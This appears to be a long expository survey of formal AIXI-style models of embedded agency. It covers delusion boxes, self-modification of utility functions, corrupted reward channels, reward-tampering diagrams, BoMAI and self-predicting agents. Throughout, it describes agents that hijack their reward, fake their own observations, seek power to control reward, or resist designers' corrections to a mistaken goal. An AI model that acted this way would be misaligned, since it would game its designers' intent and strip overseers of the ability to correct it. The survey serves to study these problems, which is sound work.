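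Hutter's formula determines an action for each history, so one can ask what AIXI would do with an anvil and argue about the answer. The space-time equation, which Orseau and Ring offered in place of AIXI, only ranks initial programs. Its best program would not drop an anvil on itself unless that served the utility function, but this follows from the definition and doesn't explain how the program would recognize the danger.

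Critics of AIXI soon adopted the framework and ran into the problem that the equation had avoided. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use a similar model for an agent that reasons about its own future behavior and approves a change to itself only if it can find a suitable proof. They warn that if the agent's methods of reasoning about its successors are too powerful, those methods become inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if they are too weak, it cannot approve even obviously good ones.

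## Models of agents that tamper with their rewards, inputs or goals

Orseau and Ring's space-time equation made the whole agent part of its environment. Other models keep Hutter's cycle of action and percept but let the agent's actions change one part of it, such as its reward sensor or its stored goal. Hutter models the agent and its environment as two separate machines, so nothing the agent does can change what it wants. Anyone who models tampering accepts that this may not be true of a real robot, and so accepts part of the dualism charge.

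AIXI's hypothesis class already includes programs in which some action short-circuits the reward sensor, because the sensor is part of the process that links actions to percepts. Modeling this kind of tampering requires no change to Hutter's formula, only an admission that the reward AIXI receives may differ from the one its designers intended. But the formula holds the agent's goal and its rule for choosing actions fixed, so modeling an action that alters either of them requires new mathematics.

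### The delusion box

According to LessWrong's wiki, Yudkowsky had argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users wanted. Ring and Orseau gave a similar idea a formal model. Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. Every action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program $d_t$ for the box. When the world sends the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

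$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace it with any other program, including one that always shows the maximum reward.

Ring and Orseau ask which of their four agents would use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent, which includes AIXI, would use it to set its reward to 1. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if the agent would earn full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

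$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With $\bar r$ = 0.6, the threshold is about 71 percent. Both estimates are biased against using the box, so the agent may well start using it sooner.

The goal-seeking agent would show itself the observations that count as success. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so if three faked observations are enough and reaching the goal without the box takes ten actions, the agent uses the box when $P$ exceeds 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent would feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would avoid constant use of the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from the output of a program it wrote itself.

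The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only its reward and still sees everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they lose sight of the world. This is dangerous if the world can also rewrite their code, because they need information to protect themselves. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding or by eliminating threats, and then use the box. The prediction-seeking agent faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", since watching for danger means making prediction errors.

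Requiring proof before any change to the agent's code, as a Gödel machine does, would not help either, because the box changes the agent's input, not its code.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. But an agent that seeks only knowledge is of little use to a designer who wants it to do something else, such as tidy rooms. Bill Hibbard raised a similar objection in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He found the agent's utility function too specialized and looked for a remedy that would suit many kinds of human-designed agents.

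### Three ways to value a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues, including Hutter himself, developed ideas from a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx program in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They assume that any agent with versatile actuators can in principle modify itself if it is part of its environment, and they call the standard model unrealistic for such an agent. One of their examples is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, which is another form of the anvil problem.

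In their model, each action has a visible part, which affects the world, and a hidden part, which selects the agent's next policy or its next utility function. The agent values an action $a$ after a history $h$ by

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u(h')+\gamma\,V(h')\big]$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the next percept, $\gamma$ is the discount on later utility, and $V$ is the value of everything that follows. The formula leaves two choices open. The agent can judge the future by its present utility function $u$ or by the one it will have then. It can also assume that its later actions will follow either its present policy or a modified one.

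Everitt and colleagues illustrate the choices with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit, along with a normal chess move, a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose honest play earns an expected 0.5 per step and the discount is 0.9. The command doesn't affect the first step, but after that all moves have equal utility under the new function, and the agent's play is worth only 0.1 per step under the original one.

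| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to act later | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | The modified one | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, because everything will then look perfect. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options and may give the command by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse, since it can predict that its later self would play badly. Everitt and colleagues prove all three results in general. For the realistic agent, they show that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes to itself, whereas Hibbard had shown only that one such policy exists.

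They also write that agents built on a dualist view of the world are typically ignorant. AIXI fits this description, so the theorem about ignorant agents supports the critics' claim that a dualist agent can wreck itself without recognizing the danger. But the model assumes that the agent's predictions of its percepts never depend on its earlier modifications, so it excludes the kind of learning Wyeth later described, in which an agent survives small disturbances and notices their effects.

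Realistic agents have problems too. If the designers made a mistake in the original goal, a realistic agent resists their attempts to correct it. If it is supposed to learn its goal gradually, it has a reason to stop learning and keep its current goal. It may also switch off any exploration that lowers its expected utility. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess agent might still reprogram the chessboard software to report wins.

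### True and observed reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg, 2017) models an agent whose reward signal can be false. Each state of the world has a true reward, which the designers care about, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one, and in most states the two are equal. In one example, a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, so it observes a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is.

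In one real case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets over and over, which earned it a high score while it lost every race.

Without some limit on the corruption, no agent can solve the problem. Suppose the robot can stand in the shower or work in the kitchen, and it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These observations may be correct, or the true rewards may be 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. The robot would observe the same things in either case, so it cannot learn from experience which is true.

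| Robot's plan for 100 steps | True reward if observations are correct | True reward if both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always shower | 100 | 0 |
| Always kitchen | 0 | 100 |
| Half and half | 50 | 50 |

Every row adds up to 100, so no plan can guarantee more than 50. The general proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in the same way. It shows that any agent's worst-case loss, compared with an agent that knows the truth, is at least half the largest worst-case loss any agent can have.

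Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can still do badly if it treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt. It can lose almost as much as possible even if it can move freely, good states are common and at most two states are corrupt. With ten risky states, the long-run loss can reach 90 percent of the reward per step.

Their main remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while in a different state. An ordinary reinforcement learner finds out how good the shower is only by standing in it, where its sensor fails. Suppose people in the kitchen and the hall tell the robot that showering is worth 0, while in the shower it still observes 1. If the robot knows that at most one of the three rooms is corrupt, it can trust the majority. In general, the agent can learn the true reward if it can assess every state from a place known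 to be safe or from more than $2q$ places, where $q$ is the largest possible number of corrupt states. Stories can provide such information because people can tell them anywhere. Careful human evaluations in a laboratory can also provide it.

When no second source is available, the agent can use quantilization, an idea from Jessica Taylor. It picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, a threshold of about 0.97 limits the long-run loss to about 6 percent. This guarantee holds only if good states are plentiful and the agent can stay in the state it picks. Ordinary random exploration does not give the same protection, because random moves may mostly lead to corrupt states.

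Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0, while that of each goal tile was 0.9. They ran each agent 100 times for a million cycles. The table gives average rewards for Q-learning, a standard method, and for a quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.2.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning, observed | Q-learning, true | Quantilizing, observed | Quantilizing, true |
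|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.838 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.934 | 0.594 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.918 | 0.738 |

A designer who saw only the observed rewards would often think the two agents equally good. The quantilizing agent's true reward also varied widely between runs, because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile. With the threshold of 0.8 that the theorem recommends, it earned 0.765 with four goal tiles but only 0.049 with one. The theorem's guarantee does not strictly apply here, because the grids have far fewer good tiles than it assumes.

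### The whisky test

Later in 2017, several of the same people helped to build a set of small test worlds at DeepMind, described in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, the agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to a goal. The paper presents this test as a departure from the usual dualist assumption, because an object in the world changes how the agent chooses.

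The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 50 at the goal and has at most 100 steps. The whisky is worth 5 points but raises the agent's exploration rate, so 90 percent of its later moves are random. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) used the same percentage in a smaller version of the test.

Suppose the route through the whisky takes four steps and the detour around it takes six. An agent that expects to walk straight after drinking values the whisky route at 50 + 5 − 4 = 51 and the detour at 44, so it drinks. If it then stumbles and the whole trip takes 40 steps, it scores 15. If it never reaches the goal, it scores −95. Drinking scores higher than the detour only if the whole trip takes fewer than 11 steps.

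Leike and colleagues ran two deep reinforcement-learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on all the test worlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward fairly well but struggled to reach the best possible score in the group of tests that includes the whisky. But the whisky is a milder hazard than an anvil. Each episode starts afresh, so an agent can get drunk many times and learn from the low scores without any concept of itself.

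*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reused these worlds with agents built on language models. The first paper described the whisky only as an "item" worth 5 points, so its agent had to discover the danger through experience.

### Tampering as a path in a diagram

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for designs that give an agent no reason to tamper, however capable it becomes. They draw the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its reward. Removing every such path through the reward function therefore removes the motive to tamper with it. A path that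 remains shows that a motive is possible but doesn't prove that one exists.

Their running example is a grid with rocks and diamonds that the agent can push into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. The observed reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t=\theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\theta^{\text{rock}}_t\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The two parameters $\theta$ are tiles in the grid, and each switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. The program mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes the user's tile, the user corrects both parameters. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best version of each design would do.

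| How the agent judges future states | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward function is then in place | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present reward function, knowing that later changes will alter its choices | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, ignoring the effect of later changes on its choices | Neither avoids the user nor touches the parameters, and collects diamonds |
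| By its best estimate of what the user intended | Visits the user to find out, then collects diamonds |
| By the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that this function would reward diamonds, and collects them |

The agents in the second and third rows value the future as the realistic and ignorant agents of 2016 do, but their merits are different here. The realistic agent protects a mistaken goal, while the ignorant agent lets the user correct it because it does not foresee that the correction will affect its later choices. Everitt and colleagues conclude that which design is better depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than letting the user make changes. An agent that cannot represent changes to its own decision-making has no motive to prevent them, which is a use for dualism that neither side had emphasized in the argument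 about anvils.

The last two designs can plan for a correction without resisting it, but each has a weakness. The agent that estimates the user's intention relies on its designers' assumptions about how the user's feedback relates to that intention. It may also try to learn more in ways the user doesn't want, such as interrogating them by force. The agent that imagines a safe policy may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under that policy.

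All these results require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Soares's Precommitment game has the same structure, since Omega inspects the robot's registers before agreeing to trade.

The agent can also falsify the inputs to the reward function instead of changing the function itself. In a second version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It sees four tiles, so it covers all four with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area to collect the reward. This is the delusion box problem again, and Hibbard's remedy applies. The designers calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that has just covered its lens still knows where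 the real diamond is, so the pictures earn it no extra reward. The remedy works only if the designers can infer the agent's beliefs from its internal state, and if the agent sometimes gets an undistorted view.

### What stays outside the world

Everitt and colleagues write that reward tampering can count as one of the problems of embedded agency that Demski and Garrabrant described. Since Hutter is a coauthor, this is a clear acknowledgment of the subject the critics raised. But they concede only part of the boundary between agent and environment, because each of their models still includes something the agent cannot affect.

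- In the model of the delusion box, the world cannot read the program that the agent gives to the box. When Ring and Orseau later let the world rewrite the agent's code, an outside computer still runs it.
- In the 2016 model, the agent can change its policy or its goal but not its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues also give it full knowledge of what each modification does, and name learning about these effects as an important next step.
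- In the 2017 model, the agent always knows which state it is in, and the corruption in each state never changes. The agent can walk into a corrupt state but cannot build a delusion box of its own, which Everitt and colleagues list as an open problem.
- In the 2019 model, the agent has fixed channels for actions and observations, and it chooses its actions freely.

None of the four gives the agent a processor that takes time, uses energy or breaks. An action may select a bad policy for the next step, but something outside the model computes that policy without fail. None of them can represent Soares's HeatingUp game, in which Omega responds to the heat of the robot's computation. The whisky test goes a little further, because the world can alter the agent's decision-making, but the computer that runs the agent is still not on the grid.

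This leaves the anvil problem only partly modeled. A designer can represent the anvil as an event that replaces the agent's policy with a useless one, and a realistic agent will then avoid it. But the designer has to supply the knowledge that anvils have this effect, which critics say AIXI could never learn.

### Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter on AIXI

Hutter later co-wrote a blunter statement in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020). They write that people cannot make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks because of its "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". They expect AIXI to seek power over the world in order to control its own reward, and they say this follows directly from the instruction to maximize reward.

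Yudkowsky and Bensinger had made the same prediction, but the agreement concerns AIXI's goal, not its inability to recognize its own hardware. The statement also limits what Hutter can mean when he calls AIXI a gold standard. Even if AIXI is the best possible agent at collecting reward, by this account it is not the best at doing what the provider of the reward wants.

Cohen and colleagues offer no proof that AIXI would end this way. They refer to Ring and Orseau's arguments about the delusion box, which are incomplete. An AIXI with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior might also be an exception, because the prior could hold it to a harmless policy that doesn't tamper with the reward channel.

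Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which takes much from AIXI but maximizes only the reward within the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. Its actions can affect the outside world only after the episode ends, so power there can't increase the reward it maximizes. To explore, it hands control to a human mentor for an episode. Under their assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would, and that it very probably ends up with no ambitions outside the room.

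BoMAI might come to believe a world model in which outside events affect its reward. To prevent this, its prior penalizes models that use a lot of memory. The second proof therefore assumes that a dangerous model of this kind, if accurate, always needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence that agents use more memory in larger environments, but they have not proved the assumption. Like AIXI, BoMAI is far too demanding to run.

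BoMAI's safety depends on a boundary that somebody has to build, with walls, a door and an operator in place of the private tapes in Hutter's original model. A year earlier, Hutter and his co-authors had written that they did not expect isolating the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. BoMAI's designers rely on more than isolation, since the end of the episode also removes the agent's motive to break out. But that motive is absent only if the agent cannot affect the outside world, and through it the current episode's reward, while the door is shut.

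## Versions of AIXI that predict their own actions

AIXI's hypotheses predict what the agent will perceive and take its actions as given. An agent that is part of its world could use hypotheses that predict both, because the laws that produce its percepts also produce its behavior. In a 2007 list of open questions, under the heading "Actions as random variables", Hutter wrote that one such alternative to AIXI's mixture still seemed possible. Between 2015 and 2025 he and his co-authors tried several versions of the idea, as did researchers at MIRI.

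### Actions as means and as evidence

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, drop the dualist view and find that expected utility is then "no longer straightforward" to calculate. They give the environment a hidden state, which holds information about the agent that the agent cannot see. This state can influence both the agent's actions and its perceptions, so the agent's model of the world includes probabilities for its own actions. The work began at a MIRI-sponsored workshop in Canberra.

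An action can then be both a means to an end and evidence about the agent's surroundings. For example, looking at cat pictures is a way to procrastinate, and it may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad.

A dualist agent has a probability distribution over percepts for each action and simply averages. With a hidden state $s$, the right distribution depends on whether the agent should treat its own action $a$ as evidence about $s$. Philosophers have two main answers. Evidential decision theory says yes:

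$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

Causal decision theory says no, on the ground that the action does not bring the hidden state about:

$$P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

The only difference is in the last factor. For AIXI the two rules agree, because no hidden state influences its actions.

Suppose half the population carries a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Somebody hands the agent a kitten. Infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1, and having the parasite is worth −10.

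| | Chance of parasite if agent pets | Chance if it does not | Value of petting | Value of not petting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.8 | 0.2 | −7 | −2 |
| Causal | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | −5 |

The evidential agent leaves the kitten alone. The causal agent pets it and is better off, because petting does not infect anybody.

Everitt and colleagues judge a rule by whether it wins, and by that standard the causal rule also fails. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts \$1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave another one containing \$1,000. The evidential agent takes only the closed box and usually gets the million. The causal agent takes both, since its choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and usually gets \$1,000. If the prediction hasn't been made yet, the causal agent would pay \$300,000 for a contract that fines it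 for taking both. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither rule is the final answer.

An agent like AIXI also acts many times, so the evidential rule has two versions: the agent can treat either its next action alone or its whole plan as evidence. In a longer version of the kitten example, a doctor will cure the parasite for a fee of 4. An agent that doesn't see the doctor meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if it is infected and 1 if it is healthy. Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, but they disagree about whether to see the doctor.

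| What the agent counts as evidence | Its estimated chance of illness without the doctor | Value without the doctor | Value with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | 43% | −4.3 | −4 |
| Whole plan | 35% | −3.5 | −4 |

The second agent reasons that it is the kind of agent that would not pet a kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and stays at home. This is a mistake, because the real chance of infection is 50 percent. The causal rule has only one sequential version, because an agent that never treats its actions as evidence learns nothing from planning further actions.

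Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action some probability, since the evidential rule cannot condition on an action with probability zero. That excludes the division by zero in Demski and Garrabrant's example with the \$5 and \$10 bills, but it makes the model slightly wrong about the agent, whose real policy is deterministic. The causal rule's answer can change when the designer moves uncertainty from the hidden state into the chance events that follow, and nobody has a general principle for where the uncertainty belongs.

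They also concede that neither rule is fully physicalist, because the agent still doesn't model the environment as containing itself. If the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program with the same source code, the two choices must match. Their diagrams don't represent this logical link because they show only causal ones.

### Reflective AIXI

To predict its own actions reliably, an agent needs a hypothesis that can compute what it will do, and AIXI has none. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, at MIRI, removed this obstacle in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015) by giving AIXI and its environments access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the probable output of any program, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could make the oracle wrong by querying it about the program's own output and then printing the opposite. To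 prevent this, the oracle can answer such a query at random, so that the program prints 0 or 1 with equal probability and neither answer is wrong. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), which Fallenstein and Taylor wrote with Christiano, proves that such an oracle exists. With it, AIXI is no harder to compute than its environments, and an environment can contain another AIXI.

A player in a game has a grain of truth if its beliefs give some probability to what the other players actually do. It is difficult to find a rich class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, used reflective oracles to construct such a class. In Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a Bayesian agent keeps its grain of truth even among equally powerful agents. Wyeth,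 Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, found in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to the original problem, and they supplied one.

Reflective AIXI is a repair designed by AIXI's critics, but Wyeth and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, call it an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness", mainly because some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate the agent. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI itself is not limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter also name a serious limitation. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

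### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), by Catt, Grau Moya, Hutter and colleagues, uses self-prediction for a different reason. AIXI searches every possible future after each percept and then discards the results. Game-playing programs such as MuZero need less computation because they train a network to predict the moves their search will select. The paper's agent, Self-AIXI, is an idealized agent of this kind.

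It keeps AIXI's mixture over environments, $\xi$, and adds a mixture over policies that it might be following:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

Here $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ is the weight of policy $\pi$ after the history $h$. Policies that predicted the agent's past actions well gain weight, just as environments gain weight by predicting its percepts. The agent then chooses

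$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. This formula has a single $\max$, for the present action, because Self-AIXI does not assume that it will choose well later. It makes a forecast of its later choices from its record, and as it picks better actions, the forecast improves too.

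Predicting its own actions can also lead an agent to make a worse choice. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth 2025) describes an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 0.6, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump in and swim, which is worth 1. An agent that predicts it is equally likely to swim or sink values the jump at 0.5, so it stays where it is. If it did jump, it would certainly swim, because swimming would then be its best action. But it never learns this unless a wave washes it off the beach.

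Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's in the long run, under conditions that rule out cases like this one. One condition is that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class of policies it considers. The paper gives no example of such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues later built one with a reflective oracle. Another condition limits how badly the agent may misjudge the results of actions it doesn't take. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this condition holds except in some exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it "essentially assumes the conclusion", since for the swimmer the condition amounts to knowing in advance that it will swim.

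They also tested approximations of both agents in five small environments. The self-predicting one did better in three and equally well in the other two.

Self-AIXI has beliefs about itself, which AIXI lacks, but it is still dualistic. Its weights for policies and its weights for environments are separate, so learning about its own behavior does not change its beliefs about the world. For example, it could not treat its fondness for a kitten as a symptom of an illness. Catt and colleagues do not claim that Self-AIXI avoids dualism, and they describe Orseau and Ring's work and the 2016 grain-of-truth paper as going further and dropping it.

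### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to drop AIXI's dualist assumption is to apply Solomonoff induction to the entire history, including actions. Wyeth recalls that when he began working with Hutter, he convinced himself that this change had solved the problem. Other researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. Wyeth and Hutter analyze the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI.

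Each of its hypotheses $\nu_i$ is a program that generates actions and percepts in turn, with no input from outside. Their weighted sum is Solomonoff's universal distribution over whole histories:

$$\xi_U(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)$$

To predict the next percept, the agent conditions on the history $h$ and on the action $a$ that it is considering:

$$\xi_U(e\mid h,a)=\sum_i w_i(h,a)\,\nu_i(e\mid h,a),\qquad w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\xi_U(h,a)}$$

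The numerator contains the probability that hypothesis $i$ assigned to the agent's own actions, so a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts what the agent does. When the agent considers a possible action, hypotheses that predicted that action also gain weight within its deliberations.

For example, a robot might give equal weight to two hypotheses. In one, its chip is sound and it goes left with probability 0.9. In the other, its chip is faulty and it goes left with probability 0.3. Whichever way it goes, it will later receive a reward of 1 if the chip is sound and nothing if the chip is faulty. Going right also gives an immediate reward of 0.2.

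| | Weight of "sound" if it goes left | Weight if it goes right | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Joint AIXI | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.325 |

AIXI goes right and takes the extra 0.2, while Joint AIXI goes left because that is better news about its chip. Wyeth and Hutter identify Joint AIXI's way of choosing as a form of the sequential evidential rule that counts only the next action as evidence.

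Unlike AIXI, Joint AIXI can believe that the robot's behavior depends on the state of its chip. But it makes limited use of this belief. Wyeth and Hutter have it plan as AIXI does, with a $\max$ for every future cycle, so it still assumes that it will choose well after any accident. Giving it Self-AIXI's one-step planning would remove that assumption, and Wyeth and Hutter say the same methods would apply.

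### An environment that copies the action

It is harder to establish whether joint AIXI learns. Solomonoff's convergence theorem requires the data to come from one of the agent's hypotheses. AIXI's percepts can meet this requirement, but joint AIXI's history can't, because it includes the agent's own actions, which are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses generate. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about these actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

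They test it on about the simplest environment there is. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its reward is always equal to its last action:

$$\mu^{\mathrm{id}}(e_t\mid h,a_t)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }e_t=a_t\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never assigns a reliably high probability to the pattern, though a person would notice it within a few steps. The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it.

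AIXI's mixture gives all the percepts so far a combined probability that never falls below some fixed positive number, because the copying environment has a fixed share of the prior and predicts every percept with certainty. AIXI's prediction errors must therefore shrink toward zero. Joint AIXI's mixture keeps giving the correct percept too little probability, so its combined probability goes to zero. Giving the correct percept a probability of 0.9 fifty times would alone reduce the combined probability to about 0.5 percent.

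Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI with Solomonoff's normalization, which removes the semimeasure loss, learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class. This holds even if an adversary picks the actions, as long as the percepts keep coming.

Together the theorems trace joint AIXI's persistent error to the probability it leaves unassigned. Suppose it gives the correct percept a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.01, leaving 0.19 unassigned. Normalization raises the first figure to 0.8/0.81, or almost 0.99. In the copying environment the normalized prediction approaches certainty, so the probability of the wrong percept must approach zero. If the missing probability stands for death, as Martin and colleagues proposed, joint AIXI could go on expecting to die in a world where nothing threatens it. AIXI makes the opposite error, since its expectation of death fades even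 when the danger is real.

Normalization is only a partial remedy. The theorem does not cover environments with any element of chance, such as the two buttons whose rewards depend on coins, and Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to them. The theorem also doesn't establish how fast the agent learns, whereas the total error of AIXI's predictions is bounded.

Wyeth and Hutter briefly mention another remedy. Each hypothesis would predict both actions and percepts, but its weight would be adjusted only by how well it predicted the percepts. This mixture would give any sequence of percepts at least a constant fraction of the probability AIXI gives it, so the copying environment could not defeat it. They call it "rather fascinating" because it seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning while judging them by causal standards. They do not develop it into an agent.

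### Why the real case is still open

No adversary would pick joint AIXI's actions. The agent would pick them itself, and it may never produce a sequence of the harmful kind.

In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. If joint AIXI settled on that early, its whole history would follow a simple rule. Solomonoff's theorem would then apply to actions and percepts together, and the agent would learn the pattern. But whether it settles on 1 depends on its predictions, and their accuracy is the point in question. The harmful sequence has to be uncomputable. This requirement does not rule out the problem for joint AIXI, because its own choices are uncomputable.

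The theorem is also about prediction, and an agent that leaves some probability unassigned may still rank its actions correctly. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

This partly supports both sides. Wyeth writes that "it seems MIRI had a point", since the agent loses its guarantee of learning when its actions become part of the prediction problem. He and Hutter also think the technical trouble justifies Hutter's original design, in which AIXI treats actions as input and can therefore learn to predict a computable environment whatever actions it takes. On this account, the dualism was a way to get theorems, and the copying environment is an example of what goes wrong without it.

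Reflective oracles avoid the difficulty, because the agent's actions then come from within its hypothesis class. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth combines them with joint prediction and one-step planning, and calls the result self-reflective AIXI. He illustrates its advantage with Samuel Alexander's example of a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. The robot could earn 10 in a contaminated room and 5 in a clean one, but radiation in the contaminated room flips bits in its memory, and it behaves so erratically that it earns only 3 there. AIXI keeps going back to the contaminated room because it plans each time as if it will behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI learns to expect its own erratic behavior and goes to the clean room.

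The swimmer and cleaning robot examples favor different agents. An agent that trusts its later choices swims to the better island but keeps returning to the radiation, and an agent that forecasts them does the reverse until it has enough experience of itself. Wyeth thinks some such trade-off may be unavoidable. He hoped to show that an agent with enough initial confidence in itself does nearly as well as AIXI wherever the dualist assumptions hold. He has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

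He did find that with reflective oracles it matters little whether the agent starts with separate beliefs about itself and the world, as Self-AIXI does, or with joint ones. Each set of beliefs gives every history at least a constant fraction of the probability the other gives it. A self-predicting agent can therefore learn whether it is part of its world, regardless of whether it starts as a dualist.

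### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues, again including Hutter, build the most ambitious theory of this type. They call AIXI a "decoupled" agent, their term for a dualist one, and think this handicaps it particularly in environments with other agents. To predict a rival, AIXI would have to predict what the rival expects AIXI to do, so it would need to see itself as a part of the world that others can predict.

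Versions of AIXI that predict their own actions replace environments with universes. A universe is a hypothesis about everything, including the agent, the way it learns, and any other agents. The agent uses both its percepts and its actions to update its beliefs about which universe it lives in. It may then find that its own choices are evidence about what other agents will do.

Suppose two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Let $q$ be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating has an expected value of $3q$ and defecting $q+5(1-q)$, so the self-predicting agent cooperates when $q$ exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent. A causal reasoner defects whatever $q$ is, because its choice has no effect on its twin's.

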